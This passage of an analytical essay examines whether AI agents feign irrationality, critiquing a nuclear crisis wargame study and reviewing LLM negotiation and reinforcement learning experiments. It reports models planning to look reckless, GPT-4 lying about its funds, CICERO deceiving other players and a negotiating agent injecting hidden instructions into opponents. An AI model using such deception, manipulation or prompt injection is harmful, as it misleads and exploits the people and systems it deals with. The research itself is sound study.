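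The remarks about accidents are better evidence, because the models that made them seem to have been playing Alpha, whose brief doesn't recommend looking unstable. Gemini wrote about convincing "Beta" that it was prone to risk, and GPT-5.2 wrote about what "Beta" might now believe. Both models saw that an opponent would misread an accident as recklessness and that this could help them. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. These remarks are only a handful of sentences out of about 780,000 words, but they suggest that the idea of looking unstable can occur to a model whose role brief doesn't contain it.

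### A game that rewarded escalation

Players didn't need to feign madness to make a nuclear threat believable, because the rules gave a sane player trying to win good reason to carry it out. A player who launched a nuclear attack alone gained territory and could win by knockout. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both players chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, and no game ended that way.

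Another rule favoured using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. Threats against cities, with hidden values of 850 and 950, counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne intended this to preserve the distinction between threatening and acting, but as a result a player gained the full territorial benefit of its largest threats only after one side had used nuclear weapons on a smaller scale.

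The scenarios also made the consequences of giving in very severe. In one, the models were told that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". If conceding and being attacked both mean the end of the regime, the target's critical risk is 100% and even a fully believable threat fails. Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that no model ever conceded anything. He suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. The second explanation requires no hidden flaw in the models, because the prompts described concession in much the same way.

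*AI goes nuclear* (2026), a news report, mentions that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation asked whether the study's design itself encouraged escalation. nick238's thread *Shall we play a game?* on the forum Hacker News repeats a complaint about a line in the study's code that tells the models nuclear options "could be important strategic tools". King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) concludes that willingness to escalate often mattered more than military capability. A rule that awards territory to whoever escalates further would produce that result with almost any players.

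A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the simulation's accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive and which caused two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach that level, although he acknowledges elsewhere that it had chosen less extreme actions both times. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once, on turn 4 of the scenario that recommended striking first. Such accidents were useful to a player trying to look dangerous, because they made it look reckless without its having chosen to be.

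The prompts also asked for much of the reasoning that Payne treats as spontaneous. Every turn, each model had to rate its opponent's credibility and say how well the opponent judged its own. Claude referred to credibility 9.2 times per game, which isn't remarkable given that the prompts asked about it every turn. They also had separate boxes for a public signal and a private action, which showed the models that the two might differ. In *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, skyresearch complains that Payne never varied these prompts and had no human players for comparison. The article gets some of the game counts wrong, but both complaints are fair. Without human players, nobody can tell whether a person given Premier Beta's brief would have blustered less than Gemini did.

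### What later experiments add

The closest thing to a replication is a small experiment by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players could set their own goals and describe their moves freely, and they found ways to avoid war. They also avoided war after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

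League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. They grant that their results can't settle the question. They ran each version only a few times and don't name the models. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had both free-form moves and open goals, and they don't know which difference was responsible. But changing Red's instructions alone was enough to change its behaviour.

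Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude, on a single decision. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game, when launching them would win immediately with no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was already winning comfortably. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90% of runs when its side was losing and never otherwise.

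GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of Payne's three models in open-ended games and among the most aggressive of Touchent's nine. The contrast fits the effect of deadlines in Payne's games, since Touchent's models had no later round in which restraint might help them. Touchent also told them that their leaders expected them to win. Touchent's models were not bluffing, because the opponent could neither retaliate nor give in, but their decisions show that a label such as "madman" or "pacifist" may fit a model in one game but not the next.

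A much larger test bears more directly on the role briefs. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked what a nuclear-armed state should do, changing only which state it was. Seven of the eight chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when the state was North Korea. Since a country's name was enough to change the advice, the whole biography that Payne's models received may also have affected their choices.

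Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the answer options. All five responses agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Payne played most of his pairings only once in a given scenario, so much of what looks like a model's personality in a single game could be chance. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a relative of Payne's Gemini, was the most likely of the eight models to recommend no escalation at all (58% of the time) and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons (1.9%). Nobody had told it to be unpredictable. It may have been erratic, or it may have distinguished more sharply between mild and desperate scenarios.

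None of these experiments tests feigned irrationality, because none gives a model an opponent whose beliefs it can exploit and compares results with and without the pretence. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that models learn about nuclear crises from a literature full of threats and displays of resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons. Leaders' private doubts are rarely published. Gemini may therefore have reproduced the madman strategy because it suited the scene, without judging that it would work. League and Dawson saw a similar pattern in Napoleonic wargames, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game.

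### A cleaner test

League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, while varying whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a menu. That would show where escalation comes from. A study of feigned irrationality would also have to vary the role brief, describing the leader of the same state, with the same forces, as unpredictable in some games, as cautious in others, and not at all in the rest. If Gemini still wrote about exploiting a wild reputation when playing the undescribed leader, Payne's nickname for it would be much better founded.

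The opponent's intelligence report should vary independently of the brief, describing the leader as erratic in some games and steady in others. This would separate the effect of a reputation for madness from the effect of behaving madly, which Payne's design combines. Delivering signals before the opponent chooses in some games, and never delivering them in others, would also help show whether the model stops acting erratically when told that the opponent won't see its signals.

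The stakes should also change, so that all-out nuclear war is the worst outcome for both sides, whoever starts it, and conceding is much less bad than being attacked. Then a threat would not be believable on its own, and a frightened opponent could sensibly concede. The experimenter could switch off the accidents, drop the questions about credibility, and measure success by the concessions a player wins and the wars it causes.

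Such a test would need more games than Payne ran. If a model's true win rate were one in three, it would take about 70 games to show reliably that it won less than half the time, nearly six times as many as Gemini played against its rivals.

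## Bluster, begging and warmth in negotiations between AI agents

Payne ran only 21 games, and his role briefs combined unpredictability with a biography. Researchers who study haggling can have models bargain over a used chair thousands of times and change one sentence of the instructions to see how the price changes. Their experiments show how much an AI negotiator gains from bluster and pleading, and how often these tactics prevent a deal. But they test the madman strategy only where failing to reach a deal does no serious harm.

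### GPT-4 with instructions to beg or insult

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early test of this kind. It covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude, all now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The models played three games. In the first, one player has $100 and proposes how to split it with another. They exchange counteroffers for up to eight rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. This is a variant of the ultimatum game, which classically allows only one offer. In the second, a seller and a buyer bargain over a product that cost the seller 40 to make and is worth 60 to the buyer, and neither knows the other's figure. In the third, two players swap two kinds of goods.

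GPT-4 then played against itself, and only the second player had a persona prompt. One prompt included the line "You must fake being desperate" and an instruction to beg. The other contained instructions to be cunning and sly, and to humiliate and insult the opponent. Each version played 80 games of each type.

Pretending to be desperate raised GPT-4's payoff by 20%. Insults had a more mixed effect. In the ultimatum game, the second player almost never got more than $50 without a persona, but when it used insults, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. Its average payoff stayed at about $49 because some games now ended with nothing for either side. The win rate doesn't include these failures because Bianchi and colleagues left out ties, and they counted games in which both players got nothing as ties. If the insulting player got $65 from every deal, for example, an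 average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of the games ended without a deal.

Of the three games, the ultimatum game comes closest to a madman strategy, because a player who refuses the last offer also loses everything. In one game, the insulting player mocked an offer of $50 and ended up with $60. Raising the offer to $60 costs the first player $10, while a collapse would cost it $50. Conceding is therefore worthwhile if the first player sees more than a 20% chance (its critical risk) that the rude opponent no longer cares about money and will refuse. In the early rounds, though, a refusal costs nothing, because the players can keep talking.

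GPT-4 sometimes turned down money even when it was given no persona. In the classic one-offer game it accepted almost any amount above zero, as a player who cares only about money should. When Bianchi and colleagues added a turn that left the final decision unchanged, GPT-4 turned down low offers, more often the lower they were. They suspect it had memorised the textbook answer to the classic game, because its reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name. An opponent therefore had good reason to believe GPT-4's threat to refuse a low offer in the longer game, but little reason to believe it in the classic one.

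The model's private reasoning helps show whether it chose a display for its effect. GPT-4 begged for effect, writing "I need to show desperation to try and get a better deal". It explained an insult, however, as a way to suit the "cunning and sly character" it had been told to play, so it was following its role and might have stopped if the role had changed.

GPT-4's begging also involved lying about facts. It told a seller that its funds were very limited and asked for a price of 45, although buyers in that game normally started with 100.

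### Confusion that was not an act

A better example of irrationality helping a negotiator involved a model that wasn't pretending. GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 an even split of $100. GPT-3.5, which had no money, replied that they should each give $50. GPT-4 explained the mistake and raised its offer to $60. GPT-3.5 made another impossible proposal, GPT-4 explained again and raised its offer to $70, and GPT-3.5 eventually accepted.

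This resembles Schelling's story about Mossadegh, whose visitors could not tell whether he understood them. GPT-4 could have repeated its first offer, but it responded to the confusion with a more generous one. Bianchi and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use these errors to manipulate an AI agent. An agent that faked such errors would be feigning irrationality without making a threat.

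Real confusion is an unreliable way to make money. GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator in the swapping game, and in 20% of its buying and selling games it apparently treated selling for exactly 40, its own cost, as its goal. An agent that feigned confusion could avoid this mistake, but it would have to keep track of the real game while acting as if it misunderstood it. GPT-4's mistakes are poor evidence that a current model would still reward a confused opponent.

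### MIT's competition

Bianchi and colleagues made up their own personas. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) looked for better ones by recruiting 278 members of the public from more than 40 countries, including students, academics and practitioners, to write prompts for negotiating agents.

Entrants could test draft prompts in a practice sale of a lamp. In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Their creators then got feedback and could revise the prompts. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, with each agent facing every other in both roles. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations. The organisers ranked agents on what they gained for themselves, what the two sides gained together, the impression they left on the other agent, and speed.

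Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told each one to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's advice. The competition can therefore show which tactics people chose and how well they worked against this model, but not what a model would choose for itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and understanding the other side's needs without judging them. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts independently and largely agreed with GPT-4.5.

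The table shows how 50 extra points of warmth or dominance changed an agent's own gains, calculated from the paper's estimates. For comparison, the average agent gained $37 when negotiating over a used table, $28 over a chair, 1,634 points over an employment contract and 1,900 points over a rental contract.

| Negotiation | Warmth, all negotiations | Dominance, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, completed deals only |
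|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | No clear effect | −$6 | No clear effect |
| Used chair | +$3 | +$3 | No clear effect | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | No clear effect | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | No clear effect | −90 points | No clear effect |

Warmth helped in all four negotiations, but only because warm agents reached deals more often. When they did reach a deal, they usually got slightly worse terms. In the rental negotiation, fifty extra points of warmth raised the chance of a deal from 63% to about 74% but lowered the agent's score on each deal by 90 points. Agents scored about 2,700 points on average with a deal and 500 without one, so the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms.

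Comparing only completed deals is a little unfair to warm agents, because they also close difficult deals that a colder agent would have lost, and those probably have worse terms. Warm agents also created more total value for the two sides combined, but their completed deals were worth no more than other agents' deals.

Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominance increased the risk of an impasse. Their main estimates don't clearly support this, because dominance had no significant effect on whether agents reached a deal in any of the four negotiations. Dominant agents talked for longer, by about four messages for every 100 points of dominance, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. But coldness was the trait that clearly lost deals. This matters for feigned irrationality because an agent can hold to one demand as stubbornly as an obstinate type and still be polite.

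These effects are averages, and warmth and dominance together explain between 0.2% and 1% of the variation in what agents gained in individual negotiations. The entrants also chose how warm to make their prompts, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways. One of the coldest consisted entirely of the words "Be the worst negotiator possible". The NegotiationArena experiment avoids this problem because it changed only the persona, and it also found that hostility lost deals.

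### Why warmth kept deals alive

Warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more often and used more positive language, and all three habits were associated with more deals. Questions can help by revealing what the other side cares about, which lets the two sides trade concessions. That doesn't seem to explain the result, since warm agents' completed deals were no more valuable in total. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, gave a simpler explanation to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, saying that warmth kept the other agent engaged.

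In the chair negotiation, the seller could get $40 from a furniture store and the buyer could get a similar chair there for $120, so any price in between would have left both better off. Yet 32% of these negotiations ended without a deal, and each failure wasted $80 of possible gains.

GPT-4o-mini was not endlessly patient with rudeness, although Curhan said in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) that people expect software to be. The model learned from human writing, in which people often walk out on rude sellers, and it may have copied that behaviour without having feelings. If so, a warm agent would have less of an advantage with a model trained to ignore tone, and that model would also be harder to frighten.

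### Whether anyone entered a madman

Entrants could have told their agents to seem unhinged, but the published analysis doesn't show whether any did, because Vaccaro and colleagues rated prompts only for warmth and dominance and tracked a few tactics that work only on AI. They promised to release every prompt and transcript once a journal accepted the paper, which would let others find any agents that feigned irrationality and see where they ranked.

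Of the printed prompts, the closest to feigned irrationality is "The Art of the Deal", which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its creator modelled it on Donald Trump and his book of that name, and instructed the agent to lie about deadlines, invent competitors, insult people, issue ultimatums and make opponents fear that it would walk away. MIT Sloan reports that opponents routinely walked away first, so the agent struggled to gain much for itself.

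Vaccaro and colleagues also printed one chair negotiation for each of several notable agents. The table lists those in which the notable agent was the seller, with its gain over the $40 the store would have paid.

| Seller | Main instructions | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | Always be nice and keep thanking people | Sold for $80 | $40 |
| NegoMate | Prepare thoroughly in private | Sold for $100 | $60 |
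| Inject+Voss | Trick the buyer into revealing offers | Sold for $120 | $80 |
| Therapist 2.0 | Build rapport, then use what it learns | Sold for $126 with a cushion | $86, less the cushion |
| The Art of the Deal | Win by any means | No deal | $0 |
| Loser | Be the worst negotiator possible | No deal | $0 |

The Art of the Deal, an agent acting as the seller, opened by demanding $150 and came down to $140. The buyer eventually offered $120, which would have given the seller the entire $80 gain available from the deal. The agent called the offer laughable, and the buyer went to the store. Sounding more frightening would not have helped, because even a buyer who is certain that the seller will never accept less than $140 does better to pay $120 at the store.

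Loser failed in the same way. Told to negotiate as badly as possible, GPT-4o-mini demanded $200 and refused to move. It behaved like an obstinate type in Abreu and Gul's model, except that those types leave their opponents something, and no sane buyer could meet its demand.

Therapist 2.0 succeeded at what The Art of the Deal was trying to do. It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, and was prompted to open with an extreme price and never reveal its own alternatives. It asked the buyer friendly questions about what they had liked in the store's chair and what they planned to do with this one. It came down slowly from $150 and got $6 more than the store's price. The cushion was the buyer's only reason to pay the difference. This single conversation was chosen as an illustration, so it shows only that the method can work.

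The agent Inject+Voss is the best evidence that stubbornness can work. It first tried prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to another AI system in an ordinary message. It asked opponents to list their first, second and final offers, and told them it would not be able to see the answer. If this failed, its instructions were to answer every offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", never end the conversation, and accept only an offer that the other side had made five times in a row. It had no instructions to be angry or make threats. It ranked second among all the agents in value gained, and in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. In the printed negotiation, the buyer revealed its final offer immediately, so the prompt injection may explain more of the agent's success than its stubbornness does.

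The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote a long private analysis before bargaining. It came first for points earned in the contract negotiations and second for the impression it left on opponents. None of the successful agents that Vaccaro and colleagues describe relied on seeming irrational.

That would be stronger evidence against the tactic if the entrants had been good at finding what worked. The agents of the 157 entrants who took part in both rounds were colder and more dominant on average in the second. Yet in the first round's negotiations over the used table, warmth had raised agents' gains and dominance had not. Entrants knew how their own agent had done compared with others, but probably could not see this pattern. Many had also assumed from the start that a ruthless agent would do best, according to Walsh. If hundreds of people could miss the value of warmth, they could also have missed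 an effective way to feign irrationality.

The scoring also discouraged them from looking for one, because an agent that frightened opponents into concessions would have lost marks for the impression it left. Each negotiation was a one-off, so no agent could build a reputation from one deal to the next.

### How little leverage a threat has over a chair

Feigned irrationality also works poorly in this kind of bargaining. Suppose a buyer expects a sane seller to settle for $80, halfway between the two store prices, which would give the buyer a gain of $40. The seller pretends to be someone who would rather throw the chair away than take less than $110. Conceding would cut the buyer's gain to $10, a loss of $30, while a collapse would lose the full $40. The buyer's critical risk is therefore 75%, so a slight suspicion that the seller is crazy isn't enough to make the buyer concede.

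A demand for $90 has a critical risk of 25%, which is easier to reach but earns the seller only $10 more. A nuclear threat can work on a 10% suspicion because the punishment is so much worse than the concession. In a sale, the worst a seller can usually do is refuse, and the buyer's other options limit the harm.

A seller who loses some deals by seeming irrational needs better terms in the rest. The average chair deal gave each side about $41. If the act cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 68% to 58%, the seller would have to gain about $48 per deal to break even.

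Threats would have more force against a side with very poor alternatives. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less in that situation, because the weaker side may have to keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. An AI negotiator for a landlord in a city with no vacant flats, or for the only supplier of a part, might therefore benefit from behaviour that failed in the competition. Neither NegotiationArena nor the competition tested such an extreme imbalance.

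Agents in these experiments could lie about facts, which was easier than feigning madness. A buyer can claim to be nearly broke, and a seller can invent a rival customer or a deadline. In its private preparation, NegoMate set a minimum price of $100, although its real walk-away value was the store's $40. If it had told the buyer that it could not afford to take less than $100, that would have been a lie of this kind.

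Such a lie has an advantage over feigned irrationality because it doesn't create an assurance problem. A buyer who believes in a rival customer expects the matter to end once he pays, but if he thinks the seller is unhinged, he may wonder whether the chair will arrive even then. The lie is easier to catch, though, because a buyer can check a store's prices more easily than a seller's state of mind.

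### What models do without a persona

Even without a persona, models differed in how hard they bargained. In the ultimatum game, the two Claude models opened with offers of about $10 or about $50, while the GPT models mostly offered about $50. Claude made the low offers without being told to. These offers left more room to bargain, and Claude 2.1 averaged more than $60 as the first player against every opponent.

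GPT-4 tended to propose a price halfway between the last two offers, which rewards extreme demands. If both sides always do this, the price approaches one third of the seller's opening price plus two thirds of the buyer's first counteroffer. If the buyer counters with 40, a seller who opens at 60 ends up near 47, while one who opens at 90 ends up near 57, gaining 10 without making any threats. In 100 games between GPT-4 agents, opening and final prices were strongly correlated, at 0.72.

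When GPT-4 played a buyer who valued the product at about ten times the seller's cost, its first counteroffer was higher than the seller's asking price in 41% of games. Bianchi and colleagues think GPT-4 believed it had to meet the other side in the middle, even when it could have accepted the offer. There is little reason to feign anything against an opponent this accommodating.

*LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models, including in six situations where one side had more power than the other. People adapted smoothly to the situation and to what they could infer about their opponents. The models stuck to positions at the extremes of the range of possible deals, whether or not they had leverage. They used few strategies and occasionally deceived the other side.

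A model that behaves this way resembles an obstinate type without pretending to be one. Its refusals could be believable to an opponent who knows its habits, because it does tend to refuse. But it would also hold out when its position was too weak to justify it, whereas a rational player imitating an obstinate type gives up the act once it stops helping. Rigid bargaining is therefore poor evidence of strategy. A better sign of feigning would be a model that held out longer when its opponent seemed unsure whether it was flexible, and gave way sooner when the opponent knew it was.

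*LLM Rationalis?* also found that better models did not negotiate better, but later results contradict this. *PieArena* (2026) tested models on business-school cases that state exactly what each outcome is worth to each side. It screened 326 chat models for ability and had those that passed bargain with one another in more than 25,000 negotiations. The best models performed as well as MBA students had in 167 sessions between people at an elite business school. Agents this capable are less likely to reward an opponent's confusion or offer more than the asking price, so tactics that worked on GPT-4 may not work on them.

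Stronger models also did better in Anthropic's office market for used belongings, where instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Instructions may have mattered more in MIT's competition than they would in practice, because every agent there ran on the same model.

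A Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models is also meant to show which model does best and why. The announcement covered in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) did not include the names of the models or the winner. If the winning models held out longer or made more threats than the losing ones without being told to, the next step would be to find out whether their training had rewarded that behavior.

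## What agents learn when bargaining success is rewarded

An agent could learn to bluster through reinforcement learning. If it threatens to wreck the deal in a few practice negotiations and the other side gives way, training makes such threats more common.

### How a display spreads

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an equation for how training changes any measurable trait of a model's responses. It is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The equation is simple for a trait that is either present or absent, such as an outburst. Suppose a share *π* of practice negotiations contain outbursts, and one training step multiplies the probability of those negotiations by *ω* on average. The share then changes by *π*(*ω* − 1). If *π* is 1% and *ω* is 1.1, outbursts rise to 1.1% of negotiations. If *π* is zero, it stays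 at zero, so an agent that never has an outburst in practice negotiations can't learn that outbursts help.

The size of *ω* depends on how common the behaviour is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts each task several times and the software strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. With each batch of tasks, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage. If *g* is the gap in average score between attempts with and without the behaviour, the behaviour's log-odds, ln(*π*/(1 − *π*)), grow at a rate proportional to *gπ*(1 − *π*), which is very slow when the behaviour is rare. With the same *g*, compared with outbursts that start in 10% of negotiations, those that start in 1% take about eight times as long to reach 50%, and those that start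 in 0.1% take about 76 times as long.

A display that agents rarely try may never spread. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes agents that had to learn to change course after failing. If too few practice attempts succeeded by changing course, the agents kept their original habits. Once such successes passed a threshold, the agents learned to switch and applied the lesson across different rules. The experiments used small artificial worlds, but the result matters for language models, which usually start out polite. A model that almost never threatens mutual ruin during training may stay polite even where the threat would have worked.

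A display can also spread without having any effect on the other side. Suppose an agent's outbursts tend to accompany very high opening prices, and the prices earn all the extra money. Training would make both more common. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". In a toy system, they showed that a trait with no influence on reward spread when it tended to appear in good answers and declined when it tended to appear in bad ones.

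They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, rewarding only correctness. Their equation closely predicted how the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training. A rise in outbursts during training therefore does not prove that outbursts work. To test whether they do, a researcher would have to remove an agent's angry words while keeping its offers the same.

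### When training rewards an outburst

Outbursts help an agent only if the other side is willing to give way. Say an ordinary negotiation earns the agent $40 on average, while an outburst earns $60 if the other side yields and nothing if it walks out. Outbursts then earn more on average only if the other side yields more than two-thirds of the time.

*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how much an agent's opponents affect what it learns. Its agents, which exchanged offers rather than words, learned to exploit opponents that conceded on a timetable. They cooperated with more complex opponents that responded to their behaviour, and reached fairer deals.

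The reward also has to leave out the later costs of a bad reputation. If the other side yields 80% of the time, an outburst in the example is worth $48. Suppose it also costs the agent $10 on later deals because people remember it. That reduces its value to $38, less than ordinary bargaining. But a developer who rewards each deal separately never subtracts the $10. Practice opponents usually don't remember earlier negotiations, so the agent doesn't lose that money in training either.

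Current work on language models could easily teach them to feign irrationality. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check. A sale price is much easier to check than lost goodwill. A seller with several buyers also risks less by driving one away. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trains language models as sellers in markets with several products, where a buyer who felt bullied over one might stop buying the others. Whether an outburst still increased the reward would depend on whether the reward covered one sale or the whole relationship.

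An opponent that is also learning may come to resist outbursts as they become familiar. In the example, outbursts stop becoming more common once the opponent yields only two-thirds of the time. The agent might then settle into using them occasionally, as the sane challengers in Acharya and Grillo's war model attack only some of the time. Or the two agents might never settle. Outbursts could become common, fail and disappear, then work again once the opponent has forgotten how to resist them.

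### Facebook's negotiators and Meta's CICERO

The best-known early example of learned deception in bargaining comes from Facebook, where in 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each agent had its own private values for the items, and some items were worth nothing to it. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised for reward against a fixed copy of the imitation-trained model.

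Some agents showed interest in an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up as if it were a concession. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites this work as evidence that trained negotiators misrepresent their intentions. Nobody had programmed the tactic, but the agents had started by imitating people, who also use it, so reward may have strengthened a habit the agents already had.

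The Facebook agents' stubbornness is closer to the madman strategy than pretending to want a hat, which is only a bluff about facts. After training for reward, the agents held out longer and more often failed to reach a deal with humans, even though they earned nothing without one. Their training partner had given in more easily than people did. An agent trained only against a compliant partner can therefore learn a bluff that fails against someone who would rather lose money than give in.

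In 2022, Meta published CICERO, an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In an anonymous online league, it finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. CICERO planned its moves with a system trained by reinforcement learning, while a separate language model wrote messages to fit the plan, so reward shaped its moves much more directly than its messages.

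Meta's researchers described CICERO as largely honest because its messages were meant to match what it planned to do when it sent them. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a survey of AI deception, citing a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England, then offered England its protection and told Germany that England had been fooled. A change of plan can explain many broken promises, but it doesn't explain this one well, because CICERO offered protection after it had agreed to the attack.

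CICERO's disputed messages concealed its intentions and made it seem more dependable than it was, which is the reverse of a madman strategy. Diplomacy gives players good reason to seem dependable, because alliances last for several turns and players remember who betrayed them. The league was anonymous, so a bad reputation would not follow CICERO into later games, but it could still hurt CICERO within a game.

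### A factory that mixed truth and lies

Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) do claim to have found a madman strategy in *Sharing is caring*, a reinforcement learning study. They simulated a factory that supplies a retailer, each controlled by its own learning agent. The retailer decides how much to order each day. The factory decides how much stock to make or buy in, and what to tell the retailer about its inventory. Prices are fixed, so the two sides don't haggle.

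In its message, the factory can report its true inventory, report nothing, or lie. If it lies, the software sends a random number between zero and the factory's capacity of 59 units. Wang and colleagues first made the factory use each option in turn, then let it choose one every day. They trained the agents over 60,000 simulated days, divided into periods of up to 30 days, and repeated each experiment ten times.

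They also varied the reward and the average customer demand, which was either ten or two units a day. Under the baseline reward, each agent's score depended only on its own profit and penalties. Under the collaborative reward, it also lost points when the other agent ran out of stock. The table shows the factory's average result, with the retailer's in brackets. The retailer bought and sold at the same price, so it nearly always lost money.

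| Demand and reward | Always silent | Always truthful | Always lying | Free to mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, baseline | 1,696 (−373) | 1,693 (−376) | 1,711 (−376) | 1,672 (−361) |
| High, collaborative | 1,653 (−391) | 1,636 (−440) | 1,719 (−407) | 1,651 (−363) |
| Low, baseline | 43 (−95) | 72 (−191) | −6 (−139) | 46 (−174) |
| Low, collaborative | 5 (3) | 110 (−88) | −10 (−135) | 34 (−89) |

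When free to choose, the factory mixed all three options.

| Demand and reward | Truth | Silence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, baseline | 19% | 40% | 41% |
| High, collaborative | 26% | 39% | 36% |
| Low, baseline | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| Low, collaborative | 31% | 44% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues compare this mixture to the strategy in Haldeman's memoir, which they describe as using irrational behaviour to confuse an opponent in coercive bargaining. But they also write that the factory could not find the better consistent strategy in either condition, which was to lie when demand was high and tell the truth when it was low. This second observation undermines the comparison. In every row of the profit table, the factory did worse by mixing than under the best fixed policy. When demand was high, mixing earned it slightly less than silence and gave the retailer its best results. It would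 be odd for a profit-seeking agent to learn a feint that loses it money and helps its opponent.

The frequencies look more like incomplete learning. A factory that chose its messages at random would use each of the three options a third of the time, and only one of the twelve shares in the table differs from that by more than 11 percentage points. With low demand and the baseline reward, the factory chose lying most often, even though always lying was its worst fixed policy. Some of the mixing may also have come from the learning algorithm Wang and colleagues used, soft actor-critic, which gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied.

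Wang and colleagues could have defended the factory better by arguing that its freedom to lie makes its reports less credible, a problem Schelling would have recognised. A factory that can only tell the truth is committed to honesty, so the retailer can learn to rely on its reports. Without that commitment, the factory might profit from a well-chosen lie once the retailer trusts it. Both could therefore learn well and still end up with less trust and lower profits than in the truthful version.

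This defence works less well when demand is high. The best fixed policy in that case was to lie all the time, and nothing prevented the factory from doing so. A random number gives the retailer no information about the inventory, so constant lying is no more informative than silence. With the baseline reward, lying beat silence by only 15 points in about 1,700, and the ten-run averages come without error margins, so the advantage may not be real. If it isn't, the factory had little to gain by learning to lie rather than stay silent.

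Even a deliberate mixture would not have been a madman strategy, because the factory could not make demands or threats, and it lied about its stock rather than its state of mind. It also could not choose what to say when it lied, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a more strategic form of lying might earn it more.

The researchers could test whether the mixture had any purpose by replacing the trained factory's messages with random choices in the same proportions. If profits stayed the same, the factory hadn't learned anything about when to lie. They could also check whether its lies clustered on the days when they changed the retailer's orders.

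### Emotions that evolved to lower a price

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that optimisation can find effective emotional displays. Language models played buyer and seller of second-hand goods in 20 cases based on Craigslist listings. On each turn, the buyer received a short persona prompt such as "You feel angry", while the seller received no emotional instructions.

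A table of probabilities determined which of seven emotions the buyer had next. For example, an angry buyer might have a 60% chance of staying angry and a 20% chance of becoming sad. Long and colleagues started with a population of these tables, tested each in negotiations and kept the best. They then combined the emotion sequences of the best tables and changed some emotions at random. They scored each buyer on the price reduction it won, with a penalty for long negotiations and no reward for failed ones.

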